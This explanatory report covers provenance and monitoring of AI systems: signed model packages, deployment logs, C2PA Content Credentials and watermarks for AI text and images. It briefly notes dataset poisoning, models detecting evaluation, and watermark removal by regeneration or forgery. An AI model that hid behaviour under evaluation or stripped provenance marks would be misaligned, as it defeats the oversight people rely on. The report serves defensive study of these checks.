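# Provenance and monitoring in AI systems: tracing outputs, training data and deployed models

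## What does it mean to trace or monitor an AI system?

Provenance is the recorded or inferred origin and history of a piece of content, a dataset or an AI model. Monitoring means checking an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions while people are using it, and whether it still works as its makers intended. A newspaper that asks where a photograph came from is asking about provenance, and so is a company that wants to know whether the model it downloaded is the one the developer published. A bank that reviews its chatbot's answers every week is monitoring.

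Both practices are new to AI but have a longer history elsewhere. Photographers and broadcasters have long attached ownership details to their material, and software engineers monitored live systems for faults well before anyone deployed a language model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring were still at an early stage.

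### One system, from data to output

Suppose a company (the provider) builds a language model and a hospital (the deployer) uses it to draft discharge letters. As the company collects text from public and private sources, it can keep a list of the datasets, with the source, licence and date of each, and a short code computed from every file. An auditor can use that list to find out which data went into the model and whether anyone changed them afterwards. Changes matter because an attacker can poison a dataset by secretly adding examples that make the finished model misbehave.

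The company then trains the model. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts each next token well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The company can log the program, data, settings and machines it used. It can also obtain an attestation, a signed statement (sometimes from secure hardware) that a given program ran on given inputs. The question at this stage is whether the training went as declared. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), who propose the *Atlas* framework for recording a model's history, warn that an outside contractor may shorten or skip steps to save money. They raise the same doubt about testing, so a careful company also ties its test scores to one exact version of the weights.

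If the company then releases the weights, it usually uploads them to a hub, a site that stores and distributes models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a record for this stage, which lists a code for each file in the package under a single signature. A hospital that downloads the package can check that it came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since, but this doesn't show whether the model is any good. Other developers may adapt the weights or merge them with another model's, and unless they name the parent model, the new model has no recorded link to it.

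Once the hospital starts using the model, the main record is a log of prompts, outputs and actions. From it the hospital can reconstruct what the system did. Tests before release are no substitute, because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different occasions, and because some models have detected that they were under evaluation. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring by what the observer wants to know:

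- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and of high quality?
- security: does it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Spoczynski and colleagues also raise the customer's question of whether the provider is running the intended model, since the provider could quietly serve a smaller one instead.

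The hospital's logs don't cover what happens to the letters after they leave its systems. A patient may post one online, or a relative may paste a paragraph of another into an email. Any evidence of origin then has to travel with the content or be stored somewhere a reader can search. For media files, the evidence may be a Content Credential, a signed record of the file's origin and edits. It may also be a watermark, a signal inside the content itself. Alternatively, the provider can keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies on request. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, object that such an archive requires scale and coordination and raises privacy concerns. The person who requests a search must also trust the provider to report the result accurately.

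### Signed statements

All this evidence is either a signed statement, a signal planted in advance, or an inference from statistical traces. These types differ most in whose cooperation they require.

A signed statement starts with a hash, the short code mentioned above. A program can compute this fixed-length code from a file of any size. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* gives the example of SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long whether the file is a single byte or many gigabytes. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different hash. NIST approves only hash functions for which it is computationally infeasible to find a file that matches a given hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

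A digital signature ties the hash to a signer. The signer has a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The procedure is short:

1. The signer computes the hash of the file.
2. The signer combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and sends it along with the file.
3. The recipient computes the hash again, from the file as it arrived.
4. The recipient runs a check on that hash, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key.

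According to NIST's glossary, a *digital signature* protects a file's authenticity and integrity and prevents the signer from later disowning the signature. It does not keep the file secret.

The recipient still has to know whose public key it is, and can learn this from a certificate. According to NIST's glossary entry *public key certificate*, a certificate identifies a public key and its owner and is signed by a certification authority, a party that recipients trust.

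Signed statements therefore need a lot of cooperation. The signer has to sign the file when it is created or soon after, the authority has to check its customers, and every platform that passes the file on has to leave the statement attached. Many platforms do not, including some social media sites that strip such data on upload, so a missing signature is weak evidence of anything.

A valid signature also has a limit, because a signer can sign a false statement. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that validated provenance does not prove that the content is true. They add that the owner of an ordinary computer can often interfere with the program that writes the provenance statement. The signature then still shows that the file has not changed since signing, but the signed account of how the file was made may be wrong.

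Signatures also depend on nobody being able to derive the private key from the public one. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A presidential order from June already requires high-value and high-impact systems to move their signatures to quantum-resistant algorithms by 2031, and Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, explain how to make the change. NIST (2026) remains confident in the new algorithms and wants organisations to adopt them faster. The concern for provenance is that if an algorithm is broken, a forger can produce signatures that look decades old, and only independent evidence of the date will distinguish them from real ones.

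### Signals planted in advance

The way a language model writes makes it possible to hide a signal in plain text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The patient should rest for two", it might assign 50% to "days", 40% to "weeks" and 10% to everything else combined. The program then samples a token, drawing it at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

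A provider can watermark text by changing how the model samples each token. In the scheme of Dathathri and colleagues, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a set of scores for the candidate tokens, and the sampling favours candidates with high scores. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can recompute the scores for a whole text and check whether their average is higher than expected by chance. Long texts give more evidence than short ones. The signal is weak where the model is almost certain of the next token, because the sampling has little choice between candidates.

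To watermark content, the provider has to act before the content exists, and whoever holds the key has to run the detector or share it. Platforms don't have to do anything, because the mark is part of the content. But nothing forces a person who runs an openly available model on a private machine to add a mark, and the absence of one shows only that this detector did not find this provider's signal. Finding a mark is good evidence but not proof, because, as Young and colleagues note, detection is probabilistic and a forger who learns the algorithm can put the mark on other content.

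### Inference from statistical traces

An investigator who has neither a signature nor a planted mark can still look for habits of style, or for the faint artefacts that image generators leave behind. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey of tracing methods, describe the general form. To find out which of several models wrote a text $y$, the investigator estimates how likely each model $M_i$ was to produce it and picks the highest:

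$$\text{suspect} = \underset{i}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(y \mid M_i)$$

The main advantage is that the provider does not have to cooperate. The investigator does need samples of human and machine writing, or access to the candidate models, for comparison. The result is less certain, because this formula always selects a candidate, even when the real source is not on the list. It also measures how probable the text is given the model, while the investigator wants to know how probable the model is given the text.

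Dathathri and colleagues point out that classifiers that detect AI-written text rely on differences between human and machine writing, which may shrink as models improve. They also note that these classifiers do poorly on kinds of text unlike those in their training data.

### How far to trust a flag

Watermark detectors, classifiers and many monitors compare a score with a threshold, and they all miss some genuine cases and flag some innocent ones. The true positive rate is the share of genuine cases that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The chance that a particular flag is right depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of genuine cases among everything tested.

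Suppose we have a test that catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and we run it on two sets of 1,000 texts.

| | 100 texts are AI-written | 10 texts are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Human texts flagged | 9 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |
| AI texts missed | 10 | 1 |

The test is the same in both columns. In the first pile a flag is strong evidence, and in the second it is slightly worse than a coin toss. With $t$ for the true positive rate, $f$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the base rate, the general rule is:

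$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Monitoring often means looking for events much rarer than one in a hundred. If one in 10,000 of the hospital's letters is dangerous, a monitor with these error rates raises about 100 false alarms for every dangerous letter, and someone has to read all the flagged letters.

Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors for AI images and video are about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research where off-the-shelf image detectors stayed below 70% precision on hard cases. A single accuracy figure combines the false positive and false negative rates, so readers can't use it to work out how often a flag will be right in a new setting. An average can also hide unfairness. Dathathri and colleagues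 note that text classifiers may have higher false positive rates for non-native speakers, so a student in that group could be wrongly flagged more often than the advertised 1% of the time.

### Four different questions

Suppose one of the hospital's letters turns up online, and the dose in it looks ten times too high. People will want to know where the letter came from (origin), whether the dose is wrong (truth), who wrote it (authorship), and why the model produced that number (the cause of its behaviour). Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

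A signature or watermark could establish that the text came from the hospital's system, but only a pharmacist can tell whether the dose is right. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) describes how even genuine content can mislead when someone takes it out of context, and cautions that technical signs of legitimacy may then create a false sense of trust.

Authorship is a separate question from whether a model generated the text. The model may have produced every token of the letter after a doctor supplied every fact and asked only for tidier prose, or the doctor may have signed the letter without reading it. The watermark would look the same in both cases, although most people would judge the doctor's role very differently.

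The cause is usually the hardest to establish. Pang and colleagues distinguish influences from the training data, from components inside the model, and from outside material such as the prompt or a document the system looked up. They define influence as how far the probability of the output shifts when the suspected source changes. If the hospital's log contained a drug table with a misplaced decimal point, that would be a strong lead. A page in the training data with the same wrong dose would be a weaker one, since the model might have made the mistake without it.

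## How do Content Credentials record a file's history?

Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, develops their format, which covers images, video, audio and documents. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, and C2PA's *News* page lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and TikTok among the companies that have since joined its steering committee. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), published in July, gives 2.4 as the current version of the specification.

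### Assertions, claim and signature

The technical name for a Content Credential is a manifest. In version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026), each manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature.

An assertion is a single statement about the file. One might give the camera model, another might hold a thumbnail, and another might list the actions someone performed, such as cropping. A camera, an editing program or an AI image service usually writes the assertions.

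An assertion called the hard binding ties the manifest to the file. It contains a hash of the file, so changing any byte the hash covers breaks the link. The manifest usually sits inside the file, and a hash can't include itself, so the software declares an exclusion range, a stretch of the file that the hash skips.

The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each one, and the software signs the claim with a private key. If we leave out the claim's other fields, the structure is:

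$$b = H(F \setminus E), \qquad C = \big(H(a_1), \ldots, H(a_n)\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(C)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $F$ is the file, $E$ is the excluded part, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the assertions (one of which contains $b$), and $k$ is the private key. The single signature $s$ protects everything because changing the picture changes $b$, changing an assertion changes its hash in $C$, and changing $C$ invalidates $s$.

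The claim also separates "created" assertions, which the signer takes responsibility for, from "gathered" ones, which came from elsewhere, such as a caption a user typed. The signature covers the gathered assertions too, but the signer doesn't vouch for them.

After signing, the software can send a hash computed from the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that returns its own signed statement that the signature existed at a certain time. Certificates expire, often within a few years or less, and a manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. A timestamp lets a validator check that the signing happened while the certificate was still valid. C2PA encourages timestamps but doesn't require them, since a camera may be offline when it takes a picture. Another program can add the timestamp later if the certificate hasn't expired by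 then (C2PA, 2025).

### Recovering a lost manifest

A hard binding is deliberately strict. If a website shrinks a photograph, the bytes change and the hash no longer matches, even though a viewer would see the same picture. Many platforms also remove the manifest. C2PA therefore allows a soft binding, a looser link that survives some changes to the file.

A soft binding can be a watermark that carries an identifier, or a media fingerprint computed from the picture. Software can use either to search a manifest repository, a database where someone has stored a copy of the manifest. The Deployment Guidance uses the term "Durable Content Credentials" for manifests that have this backup.

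Fingerprints also match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found this way. The specification forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. A soft binding can help a reader find a picture's likely history, but it can't show that the picture is unchanged.

### How edits form a chain

When someone edits a file, the editing program writes a new manifest and normally keeps the old one next to it. The new manifest refers to the earlier file as an ingredient. An ingredient can be a parent (the picture before the edit), a component (a clip inside a longer video) or an input (the prompt for an image generator).

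The newest manifest, called the active manifest, is the only one whose hash should match the current file. The older manifests describe files that the reader may not have. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, a validator without those files can confirm only that the editing program checked the ingredients when it used them. The reader is therefore relying on every program in the chain.

For example, an employee in a hospital's press office asks an AI image service for a leaflet illustration of a recovery ward.

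1. The service generates the picture. It writes an assertion that records the picture as newly created and AI-generated, and it may record the prompt as an input.
2. The service hashes the picture, puts the hash in another assertion, lists all the assertions in a claim and signs it. It obtains a timestamp and embeds the manifest in the file.
3. The employee opens the file in an editing program that supports Content Credentials. The program validates the manifest and records the result.
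4. The employee crops the picture and corrects the colours. The program writes a second manifest, which lists these changes, names the original picture as the parent and contains a hash of the new file. It signs this manifest with its own key.
5. A reader gives the finished file to a validator. The validator finds the second manifest, checks its signature, certificate and timestamp, and recomputes the hashes. It then reports that an AI service generated the picture and that someone later cropped it and corrected its colours.

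If somebody now repainted part of the picture but kept the second manifest, the hash would not match and the validator would report the failure. A screenshot would have no manifest, so the reader would need a soft binding to find the picture's manifest.

### Who may sign

Anyone can create a key pair and sign a manifest, so a validator needs a way to decide which signers to trust. C2PA publishes a trust list of certification authorities for this purpose. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a partner group that runs open-source tools for the format, describes a separate list for time-stamping authorities on its *Trust lists* page.

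The certificates identify products, such as a camera model or an editing program, and usually don't name the person who used them. C2PA moved to this approach with version 2.0 in January 2024, and its core specification doesn't attribute content to individuals or organisations.

The specification distinguishes three results for a manifest:

| Result | What the validator has found |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the rules of the format |
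| Valid | In addition, the signature is correct, the certificate was in date, and no check has shown it to be revoked |
| Trusted | In addition, the certificate leads back to an authority that the validator trusts |

A manifest can be "valid" without being "trusted", because validity doesn't require anyone to have vetted the signer. A reader who knows only that a manifest is valid can tell that the record is intact, but not whether its source deserves any confidence.

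Early users of the format relied on an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. The list accepts no new entries, but existing certificates work until they expire. Files signed before their certificates expired still validate under the older trust model. Validators may ignore the interim list, so a photograph signed under it can appear as trusted in one tool but not in another.

To get a certificate under the new list, a company must put its product through C2PA's conformance programme, which began on 4 June 2025. The programme also covers validators and certification authorities. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from the programme's staff.

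Products that create manifests receive one of two assurance levels, based on how well they protect their keys and resist misuse. The certificate records the level, and an individual device may have a lower level than the maximum for its model. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level.

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, according to the Deployment Guidance. Plenty of software is not counted, because developers can implement the specification without applying. C2PA says more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials, though many of them may use the same few products.

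It is less clear how much scrutiny these products received. The Deployment Guidance calls a pass an "independent signal" that the product implements the standard correctly. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a set of notes from a presentation shortly before the launch, describes a first phase in which participants assert their own compliance with the requirements. C2PA chose this approach because audits were complex and it wanted to start quickly.

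### What a valid result proves

A trusted result supports two conclusions: a key certified for a particular product signed the claim, and the hashed parts of the file have not changed since.

As with any signature, the signed statements may still be false, and C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". A location that the hash protects may not be the signer's own statement. Under the specification, the signer is not responsible for the accuracy of coordinates that are in the file's ordinary metadata and not in a created assertion.

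Missing credentials are weak evidence against a file, because the creator's tool may not have supported the format. The Deployment Guidance still advises readers to treat files without them "cautiously".

The conclusion about the signer also assumes that nobody else can use the key. Version 2.3 permits only signatures based on ECDSA, RSA and Ed25519, none of which resists a large quantum computer. In the near term, stolen keys and badly designed products are more likely to cause trouble.

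### The security analysis of April 2026

The most thorough outside examination so far is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026). The team included researchers from the forensics company Hacker Factor, the US National Security Agency and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They reviewed version 2.2 of the specification and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, and ran sample files through several public validators. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's protocols, a method in which researchers describe a protocol mathematically and use software to search for every way it could run, including when an attacker interferes.

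The researchers tested the system against five goals. By their reading, C2PA itself promises only the first two:

- claim integrity: validators can detect tampering with the credentials
- weak file integrity: validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers
- timestamp agreement: the signing software and the validator agree on the timestamp
- validator consistency: validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict
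- strong file integrity: validators can detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata

They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five. This sounds harsher than a talk of the same title two months earlier, in which Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) credited C2PA with making its assertions tamper-evident. Their formal models had shown strong agreement between signer and validator on the assertions. The April conclusion is based largely on revoked certificates. An attacker with a compromised key can sign a new manifest instead of tampering with an old one. Without such a key, it remains hard to alter a signed assertion unnoticed.

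**Revoked certificates.** When a key leaks or a product is found to be faulty, the certification authority can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if validators check for revocation. In a policy summary of the study, Golaszewski and colleagues report that C2PA makes this check optional because of privacy concerns, and that some conforming validators accept certificates known to be compromised. The specification allows a validator to query the authority about a single certificate, which can reveal what the user is looking at. It forbids downloading a complete list of revoked certificates, although the researchers argue that a list would protect privacy better.

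The photographer Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued and paused the service while it worked on a fix. Nikon revoked the certificates in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested the image months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the signature as valid. Verifieddit, another conforming validator, showed it as invalid, but neither tool indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

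C2PA's FAQs describe faking Content Credentials as infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards. In the Nikon case, the camera produced a genuine signature for an image it should not have signed, without anyone breaking any cryptography.

C2PA's main answer to revocation predates the study. It recommends that the signing software obtain the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, and it allows another program to add the status later. This helps to show that the certificate was good at the time of signing, but a status stored then can't reflect a flaw discovered later. Version 2.3 clarified how validators should handle status responses, but according to the researchers, neither that version nor 2.4 makes checking compulsory.

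The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed claim refers to the timestamp. The researchers found that someone can therefore replace the timestamp without invalidating the manifest, and that validators display the new date with no warning. An honest authority stamps only the present time, so a replacement should make a file look newer, not older, and the signature still existed by the displayed date. But the reader can't conclude that the file was signed on that date, which could matter a good deal in a dispute over whether a photograph came before or after an event.

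The researchers propose placing timestamped evidence inside the signed assertions. The specification lets the signing software include its own claimed time under the signature, but no outside authority vouches for that time.

**Unprotected parts of files.** Exclusion ranges can cover more than the manifest. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's location in one, and Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location without invalidating the signature. A conforming validator then displayed the false location. Such data is left unprotected for privacy reasons, since a photographer may want to delete a location after taking the picture.

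Version 2.3 advises software to include ordinary metadata in the hash where possible, and to copy what the signer can vouch for into a signed assertion. Doing so would protect the location, but it isn't required. The same version also extended exclusion ranges to another of C2PA's hashing methods, which gives developers more freedom to leave data out of the hash.

The researchers found images that one validator accepted and another rejected, and cases where validators disagreed about whether AI had generated the picture. The C2PA rules allow some of this disagreement. A validator need support only one version of the specification, and it may skip parts of a manifest that it doesn't recognise and process the rest. C2PA wants old software to be able to handle new files, but these rules also let two correct programs read the same file differently.

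Golaszewski and Krawetz had complained in February that claims did not record which version of the specification they followed. Version 2.3 added a field for this, but it is optional and validators may ignore it.

The Content Credentials on an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA timestamps should allow validation to continue indefinitely, but they are optional, so an archive can't assume that every file it receives has one.

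**Certification.** Golaszewski and colleagues also object that the conformance programme sets no security requirements for validators, relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and doesn't examine a product's source code or behaviour. This is consistent with the self-assertion that Trust Over IP described, and would help explain why conforming validators disagree. C2PA does publish security requirements for products that create manifests, and it maintains in its July guidance that products must demonstrate correctness before it lists them.

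The researchers acknowledge that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 incorporate some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4, released the same month as their study, addresses none of their concerns. By the end of July 2026, C2PA had not responded to the study on its News page, though it may have replied elsewhere.

Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. That advice seems right when someone has a strong motive to deceive. It applies less to the hospital's leaflet, because an honest service labelled the picture and hardly anyone would gain by forging the label.

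### Privacy

A record of who made a file and where can endanger its creator. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that some users want creators' identities always attached to their work, while some creators want to remain anonymous. C2PA also recognises the danger in its *Initial Adoption Assessment*, which mentions laws that force journalists to register their identity and that governments use to suppress dissent.

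Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary film-maker uses editing software with Content Credentials because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed the software. She later captures footage of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously, but the provenance data could expose her, even though she never used AI.

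C2PA asks developers to let creators choose what information a manifest includes, and version 2.0 of its core specification removed the fields that identified people. Some groups are developing extensions that let creators add their names if they want credit.

Content Credentials also allow redaction. When a file becomes an ingredient in a new one, the editing program may delete an assertion from the old manifest, such as one that gives a location. The old claim keeps the hash of the deleted assertion, so its signature still verifies, and the new claim records the redaction. To stop anyone from recovering a short assertion by hashing guesses, the signing software can mix random bytes into it before hashing. The program must not redact the list of actions or the hard binding, because a reader needs them to follow the file's history and check its integrity.

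Redaction protects against false data better than an exclusion range does. Someone can redact a location but can't replace it with a false one, whereas data in an exclusion range can be removed or replaced. However, redaction doesn't affect copies already in circulation, and the record of the redaction still shows what kind of information was there.

These protections also depend on the software. The World Privacy Forum warns that an implementation could override C2PA's privacy guidance, and a creator can't redact details she doesn't know are in the file. Opting in isn't always a free choice either, since the film-maker's distributors would not accept her work without the software.

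## How are AI-generated images, sound and video watermarked?

A watermark in an image, recording or video is a change to the pixels or sound too small for people to notice. Because the mark is part of the content itself, it can survive an upload or a screenshot that removes a Content Credential. It carries far less information than a Content Credential, usually a yes or no and sometimes a message of up to a few hundred bits (ones and zeros). Providers either add the mark to a finished file or build it in while the model generates the file.

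### Marking a finished file

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image and Meta's Pixel Seal both mark pictures that a model has already made. Each uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. The encoder takes a picture and a message and changes the pixels slightly. The decoder later takes a picture and estimates the message. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, write the marked picture as

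$$x_w = x + \alpha w$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $w$ is the pattern that the encoder computes from the picture and the message, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mark.

The developers train both networks together by repeating four steps over a large number of pictures:

1. The encoder puts a random message into a picture.
2. The training program crops, compresses or recolours the marked picture at random, as users might.
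3. The decoder tries to recover the message.
4. The program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors while keeping the mark hard to see.

To keep the mark hard to see, Pixel Seal trains its encoder to produce marked pictures that another network can't easily distinguish from unmarked ones. Training starts with strong, visible marks and gradually fades them. When Souček and colleagues required faint marks from the start, the decoder never did better than guessing.

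Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain that Google marks finished files so that one system can cover all of its image models, present and future, as well as other companies' models. The drawbacks are an extra processing step and a slight change to every picture. Google also can't easily retire an old encoder, because pictures marked with it stay in circulation and detectors must still recognise them.

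### Marking the starting noise

Most current image generators are diffusion models. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) describes how such a model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to images. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

A provider can hide a signal in that starting noise. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading among the systems that do this. For example, each bit of an encrypted message can determine whether one of the noise values is positive or negative. The encrypted bits look random, so the noise looks ordinary and the picture is no worse than usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the generation process roughly in reverse, estimates the starting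 noise and compares its signs with the message.

Gowal and colleagues accept that this design can avoid any loss of quality, but they see several drawbacks. The mark depends on one model's design, so a company with many models needs many detectors. Some schemes also make a model's pictures less varied, which is hard to test for. Detection is slow because it requires running a diffusion model in reverse, and Google expects to check files far more often than it marks them.

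### Video and sound

Developers can extend an image watermark to video by marking the frames. SynthID for video, which Google DeepMind (2024) built on its image and audio methods, marks every frame. Pixel Seal shares part of the calculation among neighbouring frames, which makes it about twice as fast.

SynthID watermarks sound by changing a recording's frequency components, the low and high tones that make it up. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google's detector flags the segments of a recording or video that contain the mark. This would help to find, for example, ten seconds of AI speech inserted into a genuine interview. The detector's documentation gives no accuracy rates.

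### How unlikely is a false match?

Suppose a provider puts the same 256-bit message into every picture, and the detector reports a mark when at least 75% of the bits match, which is 192 bits. If the decoder's output for an unmarked picture is like 256 independent tosses of a fair coin, then the number of matches $X$ has this mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu = 256 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 128, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{256 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 8$$

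The threshold is $(192 - 128)/8 = 8$ standard deviations above the mean. Adding up the probabilities of 192 or more matches gives

$$P(X \ge 192) = \sum_{k=192}^{256} \binom{256}{k} \frac{1}{2^{256}} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-16}$$

or about one in four thousand trillion. Souček and colleagues consider this a major advantage of long messages, since the provider gets a limit on false positives without having to test the detector on unmarked pictures.

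The coin-toss assumption is the weak point because, as Gowal and colleagues point out, the bits usually don't behave like fair coins. A decoder may produce 1 more often than 0 for a particular bit, or several bits may respond to the same feature of a picture. If the 256 bits came in 64 groups of four, and the bits within each group always agreed, the standard deviation would be 16 instead of 8. The same threshold would be only four standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of a false match would be about one in 26,000.

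The calculation also assumes the detector looks for a single known message. If it compared each picture with a million customers' messages, the chance of an accidental match could be up to a million times higher. The calculation also doesn't account for people who forge marks.

Google therefore sets SynthID's threshold by measurement. The detector gives a picture a score $s$, and Google compares this with the scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ of pictures that it knows to be unmarked:

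$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } s_i \text{ that are at least } s}{n + 1}$$

If none of 9,999 unmarked pictures scores as high as the new one, $p$ is one in 10,000. The detector reports a mark only if $p$ is below a chosen limit. This method requires no assumption about the bits, but it does assume that new pictures resemble those in the comparison set. It also needs a trillion pictures to support a claim of one in a trillion. A similar comparison with marked pictures lets the detector abstain when the evidence is unclear.

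### What survives ordinary editing

Souček and colleagues measured how many of Pixel Seal's 256 bits the decoder recovered after various edits. These are their averages for images and videos from Meta's own generators:

| Edit | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 98% | 86% |
| Cropping and other geometric changes | 95% | 97% |
| Cropping, compression and a brightness change together | 91% | 70% |

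A 91% match is well above the 75% threshold. A video at the 70% average would fail, although its 179 matching bits are more than six standard deviations above chance. A lower threshold would catch more of these videos and still produce few false matches, as long as the bits behave like independent, fair coin flips.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. They set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector found 99.98% of marked pictures after edits of random strength and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The next best system found 83.37% in the severe test. These are percentages of pictures, while Meta's are percentages of bits, and each company tested its own product, so the results don't show which system is better.

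Neither company includes re-recording, such as pointing a phone at a screen, in its categories of edit. OpenAI says that watermarks can survive screenshots, but a screenshot copies the pixels directly, whereas a camera adds glare, tilt and its own processing. An older system, StegaStamp (2020), was designed so that a phone could read its mark from a printed photograph. In Google's tests, StegaStamp's marks were the most visible of any system's, yet it still failed to detect them in about three quarters of pictures after spatial changes such as cropping and rotation.

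### Invisibility, message length and survival

StegaStamp illustrates a general trade-off. A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer message has to fit in the same limited space in the image.

Souček and colleagues measured the first part of this trade-off with three variants of Pixel Seal. They scored visibility on a scale where 1 means 75% of observers would notice the difference from the original.

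| Variant | Visibility | Bits recovered after combined edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fainter | 0.30 | 86% |
| Released version | 0.44 | 94% |
| Stronger | 0.56 | 96% |

A longer message can make a watermark easier to detect, even if a slightly larger share of its bits is wrong. In Meta's tests on AI-generated images, Microsoft's InvisMark kept 94% of its 94 bits after combined edits, while Pixel Seal kept 91% of its 256. Pixel Seal's result was much stronger evidence of a mark, because matching 91% of 256 coin tosses by chance is far less likely than matching 94% of 94. But if the message has to identify a customer, each wrong bit matters. SynthID has a separate score for whether any mark is present, so it can detect a mark even when the message is too damaged to read.

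The trade-off also depends on the picture, because people notice changes more easily in a logo, a sparse sketch or a slow colour gradient than in a busy photograph. Gowal and colleagues suggest that providers could leave nearly uniform images unmarked. They also found that automatic quality measures missed obvious flaws, so they relied on 10,000 human ratings for each system.

### Removal and forgery

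A watermark can survive accidental damage much more easily than an attack. A provider has to choose the mark before publication, and an attacker can then study it and adapt. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed protective signals in images, including watermarks, and found that researchers had mostly tested them against attackers who adapted little or not at all.

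*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains the main theoretical result on removal. It proves that regeneration, in which a generative model redraws a picture, can remove a broad class of marks that consist of small changes to pixels. Viewers don't miss the details that make up an invisible mark, so an attacker loses little by replacing them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that marks which change the picture's content, while keeping its meaning similar, may resist removal better. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues have a more general impossibility result that also covers text.

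According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), the winning entry in a public contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference used regeneration to remove several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high. The same paper finds that watermarks persist through standard editorial work.

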